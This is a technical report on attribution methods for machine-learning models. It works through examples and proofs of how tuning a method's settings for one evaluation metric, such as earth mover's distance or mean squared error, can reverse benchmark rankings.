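# Tuning attribution methods to an evaluation metric, and how the choice of metric affects comparisons between them

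## Attribution methods, their settings and the metrics that score them

An attribution method scores each input feature of a machine-learning model by its importance to one prediction. The features may be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. The scores for one input form an attribution map, also called a saliency map. A neural network computes its output from thousands or millions of numerical weights, few of which mean anything to a human reader, and attribution methods are one way to try to show what a given output depended on.

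Most of these methods have settings (hyperparameters) that the user must choose, and the choice can change the map a good deal. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, explained one prediction about one photograph with four methods, varied a single setting of each, and got twelve different maps. For one method, a new random seed was enough to change the map. Benchmark designers who want to compare methods at their best therefore sometimes search for the settings that score best on an evaluation metric. The ranking of the methods might then depend on which metric was used in the search.

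### A map of nine pixels

Take a greyscale image of 3 × 3 pixels and a classifier that looks for a bright bar, two pixels tall, at the left edge. For an image with the bar in the upper two rows, an attribution method might return these scores:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle row | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Bottom row | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bar gets 0.8 of the total importance and one background pixel gets the other 0.2. That 0.2 could be a mistake of the method, or it could accurately reflect what the model computes. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) illustrates the second possibility with a two-feature example. Suppose the first feature is a signal plus a disturbance, $x_1 = s + d$, and the second is the disturbance alone, $x_2 = d$. A model can recover the signal exactly by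 computing $x_1 - x_2$. Its two weights are then equal in size, although $x_2$ on its own carries no information about $s$. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Whether it should receive any importance depends on what the map is for, and the two main families of metric differ on this point.

### How the methods compute a map

A map is a function $A(f, x, \theta)$ of the model $f$, the input $x$ and the settings $\theta$. The **plain gradient** has no settings. It scores pixel $i$ by the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how much the class score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. The maps tend to look noisy, and they can miss features that matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat.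 At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no importance, even though changing $x$ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

**Integrated Gradients**, the remedy in the same paper, adds up gradients along a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with $x' = 0$, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. The scores of all the features add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Software approximates the integral with a sum over steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to get within 5 per cent of the integral. They recommend using more steps if the scores do not add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

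The user chooses a step count and a reference input. The step count controls numerical accuracy, and once it is large enough, increasing it further barely changes the map. The reference input, however, changes what the method calculates. With a black image as the reference, any black pixel in the input has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and scores zero, however much the model relies on it.

**SmoothGrad** averages the plain gradient over $n$ copies of the input, each with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added. The idea is that the gradient fluctuates sharply between nearby inputs, so a local average is more meaningful than any single value. The settings are $\sigma$ and $n$. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (*SmoothGrad*, 2017) preferred noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the image's range of values and saw little further change beyond 50 samples. They judged this by eye because they had no ground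 truth, and noted that the ideal noise level depends on the image.

**GradientShap** combines the two ideas. It adds noise to the input and draws a reference input at random from a set. It then takes the gradient at a random point between the noisy input and the reference, multiplies it by the difference between them, and averages the results over many draws. This average approximates Shapley values, which divide a total among contributors using a rule from game theory. The user chooses the noise, the number of samples and the reference inputs.

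**LIME** needs no gradients at all. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut an image into patches of similar pixels (superpixels), grey out random subsets of them, and record the model's output for each altered image $z$. They then fit a linear model to those outputs, with more weight on the altered images that stay close to the original. The coefficients $v$ of the linear model are the attribution map. In a common form the fit minimises

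$$\sum_{z} e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\bigl(f(z) - v\cdot z'\bigr)^2 + \lambda \lVert v\rVert^2$$

where $z'$ is a list of zeros and ones for the patches absent and present, and $D$ is a distance. The bandwidth $\sigma$ decides how far from the original an altered image can lie and still count. The regularization weight $\lambda$ pulls the coefficients towards zero. (The original paper instead caps the number of non-zero coefficients.) KernelSHAP, another popular method, is this same fit with a particular weighting and $\lambda = 0$.

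Nobody has a principled value for LIME's bandwidth. *s-LIME* (2022) points out that the version of LIME for tabular data uses 0.75 without further explanation, and shows that a bandwidth of 0.1 makes every coefficient zero for one wine classifier. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) gives the default as 0.75 times the square root of the number of input dimensions. It compared this default with a width chosen for each dataset according to performance, which is a small-scale example of the tuning this report covers.

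**Layer-wise relevance propagation** starts from the model's output and hands it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. At each neuron a rule decides how to split the neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, write one such rule, the gamma rule, as

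$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w^+_{jk})}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}\,(w_{j'k} + \gamma w^+_{j'k})}\,R_k$$

where $a_j$ is the activity of the lower neuron, $w_{jk}$ the weight of its connection to the upper neuron $k$, and $w^+_{jk}$ that weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose two neurons contribute $+3$ and $-1$ to an upper neuron with relevance 2. With $\gamma = 0$ they receive 3 and $-1$. With $\gamma = 1$ they receive 2.4 and $-0.4$, and as $\gamma$ grows without limit, 2 and 0. The user has to pick a rule for every layer, and a gamma for every layer that uses this one, so a deep network has a very large number of possible configurations.

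### Scoring a map against a ground-truth mask

The simplest way to score a map is to compare it with the right answer, if there is one. Benchmark designers get one by building the data themselves. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) placed T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds and trained classifiers to tell the classes apart. Because they placed the blocks, they know which pixels carry the class information, and those pixels form the ground-truth mask, $F^+$. In the nine-pixel example, the mask consists of the two pixels of the bar.

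Earth mover's distance (EMD) treats the map as a pile of earth and the mask as the shape it should have. Scale the absolute scores to sum to 1, giving $p_i = |s_i|/\sum_k |s_k|$, and spread a mass of 1 evenly over the mask, giving $q_j$. The optimal transport cost is the least total of mass times distance that turns one into the other:

$$\text{OT} = \min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,d_{ij} \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j T_{ij} = p_i,\ \ \sum_i T_{ij} = q_j, \qquad \text{EMD} = \frac{\text{OT}}{\delta_{\max}}$$

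Here $T_{ij}$ is the mass that moves from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance between any two pixels in the image. In the example, each bar pixel should hold 0.5. The lower one holds only 0.3, and the missing 0.2 lies two pixels to its right, so the mass times the distance it moves is $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$. Dividing this by the image's diagonal, $\delta_{\max} = 2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$, gives an EMD of about 0.14.

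Mean squared error (MSE) compares the map $s$ and the mask $m$ pixel by pixel, over all $D$ pixels:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\bigl(|s_i| - m_i\bigr)^2$$

The result depends on how one scales the map and the mask. If both sum to 1, the example gives $(0.2^2 + 0.2^2)/9 \approx 0.009$. If the map's largest score and every pixel in the mask equal 1, the same map gets about 0.036. Papers do not always state the convention. For example, Gjølbye and colleagues use MSE without giving a formula.

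Importance mass error (IME) is the share of importance that falls outside the mask:

$$\text{IME} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in F^+} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

The example's IME is 0.2. Moving the stray score from the right-hand pixel to the centre one, next to the bar, halves the EMD to 0.07 but doesn't change the MSE or IME, because neither formula includes distance. IME also doesn't penalise omissions. A map with all its importance on the top pixel of the bar has an IME of zero, though its EMD is 0.18. This can be desirable because a model may use only some of the informative pixels, and a map that shows only those is then correct.

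Lower is better for all three metrics as defined above. Clark and colleagues report EMD as one minus the value defined above, so 0.14 becomes 0.86, and they replace IME with importance mass accuracy, which is one minus IME. Higher is better for both of these scores, so a reader comparing two papers can easily reverse the ranking of methods.

### Scoring a map by removing features

Photographs and medical records come without a mask of this kind. Faithfulness metrics don't need one, because they remove or restore features in order of importance and track the model's output. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) defined the two best-known faithfulness metrics for images, deletion and insertion, in *RISE*. Deletion removes pixels from most to least important and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. If the map is good, the pixels the model relies on are removed first and the probability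 should fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts with an image empty of detail and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

The value used to replace removed pixels can affect the score. Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant for deletion and a heavily blurred copy of the image for insertion. They start insertion from a blurred image because a classifier may mistake an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas for a balloon. They avoid blur for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) starts insertion from a black image and considers deletion more reliable, arguing that the first steps of deletion stay close to the original image.

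On the nine-pixel map, deletion would blank the top pixel of the bar, then the lower one, then the stray one. Deletion uses only this order, so scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the same value as 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04. EMD, MSE and IME instead depend on the scores' proportions.

Masks drawn from the data and removal tests differ more deeply in how they treat suppressors. In the two-feature model above, such a mask leaves out $x_2$ because $x_2$ has no statistical relation to the signal. But setting $x_2$ to zero changes the model's output from $s$ to $s + d$, so under a removal test, a map that leaves out $x_2$ omits a feature the model depends on.

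Each side objects to the other's test. Petsiuk and colleagues object to masks drawn by people because, if a network recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, a map that marks the road is correct about the network but still loses points. Clark and colleagues doubt that faithfulness can replace a known ground truth. They cite Wilming and others, who showed that an attribution method built from the faithfulness idea can also give suppressors arbitrarily high importance. Sundararajan and colleagues distrust both kinds of test. Removing pixels may lower the network's score simply because the resulting image is unlike anything in the training data, and a box around an object excludes context that the network may legitimately use.

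The complaint about human annotators applies less to a synthetic mask, because the mask follows from how the data were made. But it still describes the data, not the model. A mask metric is better for learning which pixels carry information about the class, while a faithfulness metric is more useful for debugging a model. There is no convention for which to use. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on automatic evaluation and sorted their metrics into 41 groups, some of which cover other properties, such as whether a map stays stable under small changes to the input.

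### What tuning involves

Tuning an attribution method resembles tuning any other algorithm. Gjølbye and colleagues, for example, first fix a search space, the range of values each setting may take. For LIME, they search bandwidths between 0.5 and 30. For Integrated Gradients, they search step counts between 10 and 200 and choose between two integration formulas. The plain gradient has no settings to tune. They also set a search budget, the number of configurations tried for each method. They try 200, using a search algorithm that proposes each new configuration based on the results so far, and they saw improvement level off after 100 to 150.

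Each candidate then produces maps for a set of validation images, and the tuning target, the metric that the search tries to improve, gives each map a score. Their main experiments use EMD. The configuration with the best average wins:

$$\theta_T = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in \text{validation}} T\bigl(A(f, x, \theta),\, m(x)\bigr)$$

where $\Theta$ is the search space, $T$ the tuning target and $m(x)$ the mask for image $x$. With the settings frozen, the method explains test images that played no part in the search, and a scoring metric $S$ measures the results. The separate test images guard against settings that happen to suit the validation images and no others. Gjølbye and colleagues repeat the whole search for each dataset, signal strength and trained model, at 12 to 24 hours a run on twelve processor cores. By contrast, Clark and colleagues generally ran their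 sixteen methods with the default settings of the software libraries.

A search of this kind helps some methods more than others. It cannot improve the plain gradient, and it can do little for Integrated Gradients if only the step count can vary, because more steps just approximate the same integral more closely. It can help LIME more, because changing the bandwidth changes the problem that LIME solves.

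Matched tuning means that the tuning target $T$ and the scoring metric $S$ are the same. When they differ, the method may score worse on $S$ than it would have if tuned for $S$, and the tuning penalty is the size of that difference. For example, if LIME reached an EMD of 0.12 when tuned for EMD and 0.15 when tuned for MSE (invented figures), the penalty would be 0.03. On a finite test set, the penalty can be slightly negative by chance.

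### Three choices that are easy to confuse

A published score depends on the method's settings, such as LIME's bandwidth; on the choice of metric, such as deletion rather than EMD; and on the metric's own settings, such as the fill value in deletion, the scaling in MSE and the exact extent of the mask. Even a synthetic mask requires a decision about its extent. In the simplest task of *XAI-TRIS*, each image shows either a T at the upper left or an L at the lower right, and the mask covers both positions because the absence of one shape is as informative as the presence of the other.

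The literature adds to the confusion by using "baseline" for three things: the reference input in Integrated Gradients, the fill value in deletion, and simple competitors, such as edge-detection filters, that a serious method should beat. Changing the reference input alters the attribution map, while changing the fill value alters only the map's score. The choice of competitor affects neither. An experiment that replaces black fill with blur is therefore evidence about how sensitive the metric is, but it doesn't directly show what would happen if the methods were tuned for a different target.

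### The question for a reader of a published table

A benchmark that tunes every method for EMD and ranks them might produce a different order if it tuned them for MSE instead. Two methods swap places only if the leader's penalty exceeds the other's by more than the gap between them. Simple arithmetic shows that this can happen, and Gjølbye and colleagues ran the comparison on small images, with both EMD and MSE as tuning targets.

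The answer matters to anyone who picks a method from a table instead of testing all of them. Such tables are becoming more prominent. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype platform where researchers submit the code of an attribution method and receive a place on a leaderboard. A hospital engineer who worries mainly about false alarms, meaning importance assigned to healthy tissue, would naturally compare methods by IME. But the IME figures in the main results of Gjølbye and colleagues come from settings chosen for EMD, so the method with the best IME may not be the best when settings are chosen to limit false alarms. The engineer cannot easily repeat the search with another target, because real scans seldom come with a mask to tune against.

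## A worked calculation of how the tuning target can reverse a ranking

Suppose an image is a single row of six pixels, and only pixels 3 and 4 carry information about the class. Two attribution methods explain the same prediction. Method A has one setting with two possible values, which produce the maps P and Q. Method B has no settings and produces the map R. The largest score in each map is 1. The numbers were chosen to make the effect visible.

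| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P (method A) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Q (method A) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R (method B) | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

P highlights both informative pixels but also gives small nonzero scores across the background. Q highlights one of them and nothing else. R highlights one, partly highlights the other, and gives a fairly high score to a background pixel next to them.

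### Scoring the three maps

EMD is easy to compute by hand when the pixels lie in a row. First scale the map and the mask so that each sums to 1. Then look at each of the five boundaries between neighbouring pixels. If the map has more mass to the left of a boundary than the mask does, the excess has to cross that boundary, and if it has less, the shortfall has to cross the other way. Each crossing adds one pixel of distance, so the transport cost is the sum of the gaps between the two running totals:

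$$\text{OT} = \sum_{k=1}^{5}\Bigl|\,(p_1+\dots+p_k)-(q_1+\dots+q_k)\Bigr|$$

*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) proves the general version of this formula. The formula works because pixels on a line have an order. As *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) points out, sorting does not determine the matching in a plane, so for real images software has to solve the transport problem directly.

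Scaled to sum to 1, R is (0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0, 0). Its running totals at the five boundaries between pixels are 0, 0.3, 0.8, 1 and 1, and the mask's are 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. The gaps between the two sets of totals add up to 0.6, and dividing by 5, the largest distance between two pixels, gives an EMD of 0.120. For Q the only gap is 0.5, at the boundary between pixels 3 and 4, so its EMD is 0.100. For P the gaps are 0.11, 0.22, 0, 0.22 and 0.11, so its EMD is 0.133.

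MSE uses the maps and the mask as they stand in the table. P has four errors of 0.4, so its MSE is $4 \times 0.16/6 = 0.107$. Q has one error of 1, so its MSE is $1/6 = 0.167$. R has two errors of 0.6, so its MSE is $2 \times 0.36/6 = 0.120$. IME is the share of importance on the background, which is 1.6 out of 3.6 for P, zero for Q, and 0.6 out of 2 for R.

| Map | EMD | MSE | IME |
|---|---|---|---|
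| P (method A) | 0.133 | 0.107 | 0.444 |
| Q (method A) | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0 |
| R (method B) | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.300 |

Tuning method A for EMD will select Q, and tuning it for MSE will select P. The resulting comparisons with B are as follows.

| Scoring metric | A tuned for EMD | A tuned for MSE |
|---|---|---|
| EMD | A wins, 0.100 to 0.120 | B wins, 0.120 to 0.133 |
| MSE | B wins, 0.120 to 0.167 | A wins, 0.107 to 0.120 |
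| IME | A wins, 0 to 0.300 | B wins, 0.300 to 0.444 |

A wins on both EMD and MSE when it is tuned and scored on the same metric, but loses when it is tuned for one and scored on the other. The ranking on IME also reverses with the tuning metric, although neither search used IME.

The ranking reverses because the metrics penalize two kinds of error differently. Q omits pixel 4. Under MSE that is the largest error a single pixel can have, but under EMD it only means moving half the mass by one pixel, and IME does not penalize it. P has many small errors. MSE squares each of them, which reduces it from 0.4 to 0.16, whereas EMD counts all the misplaced mass and multiplies it by the distance it has to move.

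### The tuning penalty and the lead

Write $S_A(\theta)$ for method A's average score on the scoring metric $S$, and $\theta_S$ and $\theta_T$ for the settings that searches for $S$ and for another target $T$ would choose. With lower scores better, A's tuning penalty is

$$\Delta_A = S_A(\theta_T) - S_A(\theta_S)$$

On the tuning data, this is never negative, because $\theta_S$ is by definition the setting with the lowest average $S$. It is zero for a method without settings.

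Write $L$ for A's lead over B under matched tuning and $\Delta_B$ for B's penalty. Tuning both methods for $T$ then reverses their order when

$$\Delta_A - \Delta_B > L$$

Method B has no settings, so only A's penalty matters here. The penalty exceeds the lead on both EMD (0.033 against 0.020) and MSE (0.060 against 0.013). On IME, tuning A for MSE gives a penalty of 0.444, which exceeds the lead of 0.300, but tuning it for EMD gives no penalty because Q also happens to have the best IME.

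The condition rules out some reversals in advance. Two methods without settings cannot swap places, whatever the tuning target. Gjølbye and colleagues list search spaces for nine methods, five of which have nothing to tune, so ten of the 36 possible pairs have a fixed order on any given scoring metric. A penalty also cannot exceed the difference between a method's best and worst scores over its search space. If only its step count varies, Integrated Gradients is therefore unlikely to lose a sizeable lead this way, though it can still gain a place when a method ranked above it has a large penalty. If two methods have similar penalties, the penalties cancel and the order stays the same, even though both methods score worse.

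A penalty is guaranteed never to be negative only if both searches choose from the same configurations. A search algorithm that bases each proposal on earlier results will try different configurations for different targets. The search for EMD might then find a configuration with a lower MSE than any that the search for MSE tried. A benchmark designer can avoid this by pooling the configurations from both searches and scoring each one on both metrics.

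On new images the guarantee holds only up to sampling error. If the average EMD on the test images were 0.125 for Q and 0.120 for P, A's EMD penalty for being tuned for MSE would be −0.005. Something similar happens when people tune ordinary machine-learning models. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed seven collections of tuning runs and looked for cases where the final configuration did worse on new data than one the search had earlier ranked best. They excluded runs in which tuning had barely improved on the default. About 60 per cent of the remaining runs showed no such loss, but in about 10 per cent the final configuration did worse on new data than the default. These rates may not carry over to attribution methods, which usually have fewer settings.

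With enough images, the example's penalty of 0.033 would be hard to mistake for noise. On their brain-scan data, Gjølbye and colleagues report standard deviations in EMD of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 between images. If the difference between two configurations varied by 0.03 from image to image, its average over 500 images would have a standard error of $0.03/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.0013$. A penalty of 0.001 would not stand out from that. This calculation covers only the variation between images, and retraining the classifier could change the penalty by more.

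### How much the example depends on its numbers

The example shows that a ranking can reverse with ordinary-looking maps, but not how often this happens with real methods, since I could have picked other numbers that gave no reversal.

Both reversals occur only when the haze in P is within a narrow range, between 0.33 and about 0.42. Below 0.25, P is better than Q on both metrics, so both searches pick it and A beats B on both. Between 0.25 and 0.33, A loses on MSE when tuned for EMD but keeps its lead on EMD when tuned for MSE. Above about 0.42, B has the better MSE whatever A's setting.

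It matters less that A's setting has only two values. If the setting varied continuously, blending Q into P, the lowest EMD would still be at Q. The lowest MSE, 0.065, would be about 61 per cent of the way from Q to P, where the EMD is 0.128. That is still worse than B's 0.120, so every entry in the table of winners would stay the same.

### Why the metrics pull apart under uncertainty

An attribution method has no access to the mask, and the same setting has to be used for every image in the validation set. The best setting is therefore often a compromise, and which compromise scores best depends on the metric.

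In a row of nine pixels, only one is important. It is equally likely to be at position 1, 2 or 9, and the method cannot determine which. This calculation compares two maps, each with a total mass of 1. One spreads the mass equally over the three candidates, and the other puts all of it on position 2.

| Map | Expected squared error, summed over pixels | Expected transport cost |
|---|---|---|
| One third each on 1, 2 and 9 | 0.667 | 3.56 |
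| Everything on 2 | 1.333 | 2.67 |

Each candidate pixel has a true value of 1 with probability one third and 0 otherwise. The guess that minimizes expected squared error is the average, one third, so the even spread is the best possible map. Its error is always $(2/3)^2 + 2 \times (1/3)^2 = 0.667$. The concentrated map has an error of 0 a third of the time and 2 otherwise.

For transport, all the mass has to travel to the one important pixel. Mass at position 1 travels 0, 1 or 8 pixels, an average of 3. Mass at position 2 travels 1, 0 or 7, an average of 2.67, and mass at position 9 averages 5. A map's expected distance is the mass-weighted average of these values over all positions, so no map has a lower expected distance than one with all its mass at position 2, the median of the candidates. Putting all the mass at their mean, position 4, gives an expected distance of 3.33.

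The result depends on scoring each image against its own mask and then averaging the scores, as benchmarks do. Averaging the three masks first would make the even spread match the average mask exactly and win on both metrics. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) found the same problem in fitting probability distributions to samples. In *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, they proved that minimising the expected transport cost to samples can give a distribution with all its mass on one point, even when the true distribution is spread out.

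A metric can include distance and still favour an even spread over a concentrated map. The Cramér distance, the alternative that Bellemare and colleagues recommend, squares the gaps between the running totals instead of taking their absolute values. In the nine-pixel example, this squaring makes the even spread win, with 1.78 against 2.67 for the concentrated map. Adding up the absolute errors pixel by pixel, which ignores distance, gives both maps 1.333.

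A similar reversal appears in real data on predicting where people look in a picture. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), a map from a single observer scored better on EMD than a generic map centred on the image (3.48 against 3.72, where lower is better) but worse on histogram overlap (0.38 against 0.45, where higher is better). The paper notes that sparse predictions can do well on EMD even when they are slightly misplaced.

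If a setting controls how widely a method spreads importance, tuning it for squared error may therefore select a broader map than tuning it for EMD. But this calculation fixed each map's total mass at 1, and the result changes under other scalings.

### How scaling changes MSE

Dividing a whole map by a constant changes its MSE but not its EMD or IME, which use shares of the total. The next table gives the MSE of the six-pixel maps under four conventions. It also includes a flat map, which gives every pixel the same score and so contains no information.

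| Map | Map's largest score is 1, mask is 0 or 1 | Map and mask each sum to 1 | Map sums to 1, mask is 0 or 1 | Map and mask each have mean square 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.107 | 0.025 | 0.182 | 0.259 |
| Q | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.586 |
| R | 0.120 | 0.030 | 0.163 | 0.394 |
| Flat | 0.667 | 0.056 | 0.250 | 0.845 |

Only the order within a column is meaningful. When map and mask each sum to 1, the flat map has a lower MSE than Q, although Q marks one correct pixel and no wrong ones. The flat map's scores are all one sixth, so none of its errors is large, while Q is off by one half on both informative pixels. Tuning to minimize MSE with this normalization could therefore select a useless map over a partly correct one.

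In the third column, the order of P, Q and R also changes. A search for MSE now picks Q, as a search for EMD does, and A loses to B on MSE even with matched tuning. A programmer could produce this convention accidentally by scaling the maps but leaving the mask as zeros and ones. The fourth column follows *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), which normalises maps by their second moment, the average of the squared scores, before comparing them. With this scaling, a single extreme pixel affects the rest of the map less than when the largest score sets the scale.

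Scaling also changes the nine-pixel result. If the largest score must be 1, the even spread gives all three candidates a score of 1. Two of those scores are always wrong, so the squared error is 2, and the concentrated map now does better, with an expected error of 1.333. The best possible map gives one candidate a score of 1 and the other two a third each, for an expected error of 1.111. Some hedging still reduces the expected squared error, but by much less than before.

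Some benchmarks do more than divide scores by a constant. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes a protocol that takes absolute values and then applies min-max scaling, which subtracts the smallest score before dividing by the range. Applying this to P removes the haze and gives (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), which matches the mask exactly. Method A would then score zero on EMD, MSE and IME with the same setting, so the tuning targets would no longer conflict.

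The treatment of negative scores can matter as much. The benchmark in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) keeps only positive attributions, whereas Gjølbye and colleagues use absolute values for EMD and IME. Suppose R assigned −0.6 to pixel 2 instead of 0.6. Taking absolute values would leave all the results above unchanged. Keeping only positive scores would remove R's one false alarm, cutting its EMD to 0.043 and its MSE to 0.060. B would then beat A on both metrics, whichever one the search had used.

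## Proofs that different metrics call for different maps

Several proofs show that metrics conflict in general, not only in the invented six-pixel example, though attribution methods only partly meet the proofs' assumptions. The simplest proof is about forecasting a single number.

### Forecasting a single number

Suppose a forecaster has a probability distribution for tomorrow's value $Y$ but must name one number $x$. A scoring function $S(x, y)$ measures the error when the true value turns out to be $y$, and lower is better. The best forecast is the $x$ with the lowest expected score. For squared error, that score splits into two parts:

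$$\mathbb{E}(x - Y)^2 = \text{Var}(Y) + (x - \mathbb{E}Y)^2$$

The forecaster can affect only the second part, which is zero when $x$ is the mean. For absolute error, a small increase in $x$ raises the error for every outcome below $x$ and lowers it by the same amount for every outcome above. The two effects balance when half the probability lies on each side, so the best forecast is the median.

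*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) shows how badly a comparison can go wrong if it ignores this difference. The paper simulates an asset whose daily value is $Z_t^2$, where $Z_t$ is normally distributed with mean zero and a variance $\sigma_t^2$ that changes from day to day. A statistician who knows $\sigma_t^2$ forecasts the asset's mean value, which is also $\sigma_t^2$. An optimist forecasts 5 every day, and a pessimist forecasts 0.05. "Mr. Bayes" also knows $\sigma_t^2$ but adapts the forecast to the scoring function: $\sigma_t^2$ for squared error, the median $0.455\sigma_t^2$ for absolute error, and $2.366\sigma_t^2$ for relative error, which divides the absolute error by the forecast. The average scores over 100,000 days were as follows.

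| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The pessimist narrowly beats the statistician on absolute error, and the optimist beats her on relative error, although neither looks at any data. The condition for a reversal from the previous section applies here too. The statistician forecasts the mean, which amounts to tuning for squared error. This makes her absolute error 0.11 higher than Mr. Bayes's, which is more than his lead of 0.10 over the pessimist.

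Gneiting therefore recommends that organisers either announce the scoring function in advance or name the quantity they want, such as the mean, and use a scoring function that is *consistent* for it. A scoring function is consistent for a quantity if reporting that quantity gives the lowest expected score. If a competition uses several scoring functions that are consistent for different quantities, Gneiting would let entrants submit a separate forecast for each, which is the forecasting equivalent of matched tuning. The paper also criticises the US Census Bureau's plan to judge its population estimates by both root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error, because the two are consistent for different quantities and no procedure can minimise both.

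Some pairs of metrics do agree on the best forecast. Squared error and QLIKE, $y/x - \log(y/x) - 1$, which economists use for volatility forecasts, both belong to a large family of scoring functions that are consistent for the mean. But metrics that agree on the best forecast can still rank worse ones differently. Suppose the true mean is 1, one forecaster always says 0.5 and another always says 1.6. Their expected squared errors exceed the minimum by 0.25 and 0.36, so the first is better. On QLIKE the excesses are 0.31 and 0.10, so the second is better. This matters for attribution methods because none of them is likely to produce the best possible map.

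In the nine-pixel row, squared error likewise favoured an average, while EMD favoured a median. If a map's total is not fixed, absolute error summed over pixels favours leaving a pixel blank when it has less than a 50% chance of belonging to the mask.

### Predicting where people look

Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2018), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, apply this kind of reasoning to whole maps. Their "saliency maps" predict where people look in a picture, which is a different task from attribution. The ground truth is a set of fixations, the points where viewers' eyes came to rest.

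Researchers in this field usually treat a model and its map as the same thing. Kümmerer and colleagues separate them. A model, in their definition, is a probability density $p$ that gives the chance of a fixation at each pixel. A map is something one derives from $p$ for a particular metric $M$, by asking which map $s$ would score best on average if the fixations $D$ really followed $p$:

$$s_M = \arg\max_s\ \mathbb{E}_{D \sim p}\, M(s, D)$$

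For metrics where lower is better, the maximum becomes a minimum. They solve this problem, exactly or approximately, for six common metrics, which do not include EMD.

| Metric | What it measures | Best map |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | How often a fixated pixel outscores a random pixel | Any map that ranks the pixels in the same order as $p$ |
| Shuffled AUC | The same, but against pixels that people fixated in other images | $p$ divided by the average density for other images |
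| NSS | Average value at fixated pixels, after scaling the map to mean 0 and variance 1 | $p$ itself |
| CC | Correlation with a blurred map of the fixations | $p$ with the same blur (approximately) |
| KL divergence | Divergence between the blurred fixation map and the model's map, both scaled to sum to 1 | $p$ with the same blur |
| SIM | Overlap between the same two maps | No formula, so a numerical search finds it |

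The expected NSS of a scaled map $q$ is $\sum_i p_i q_i$. The scaling fixes the length of the vector $q$, and a sum of products with a vector of fixed length is largest when the two vectors point in the same direction. The best $q$ is therefore $p$, shifted and rescaled. For KL divergence, the best map is the expected blurred fixation map, which is a blurred $p$.

The best maps for AUC and shuffled AUC can rank different regions first. People tend to look at the centre of any picture, and shuffled AUC corrects for this. Suppose three regions attract 60, 30 and 10 per cent of fixations in one image, and 80, 10 and 10 per cent in other images. The best map for AUC ranks the regions in that order. The best map for shuffled AUC ranks them by the ratio of the first percentage to the second, which is 0.75, 3 and 1, so it puts the first region last.

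Kümmerer and colleagues then drew 1,000 sets of 100 fixations from a density they had invented, and scored the maps derived from it. The map for CC reached a correlation of 0.939, while the map for AUC reached 0.675. Both maps came from the true density, so the difference comes only from how well each map suits the metric.

Their main experiment used six published models and the fixations of 15 people on 1,003 photographs. One model, DeepGaze II, already produced a probability density. For the other five, they fitted a curve that converts map values into probabilities and a correction for people's tendency to look at the centre. The table below compares the two best models, first using the NSS map for every metric and then using each metric's own map.

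| Metric | SalGAN, NSS map | DeepGaze II, NSS map | SalGAN, matching map | DeepGaze II, matching map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 2.216 | 2.493 | 2.216 | 2.493 |
| CC | 0.749 | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.807 |
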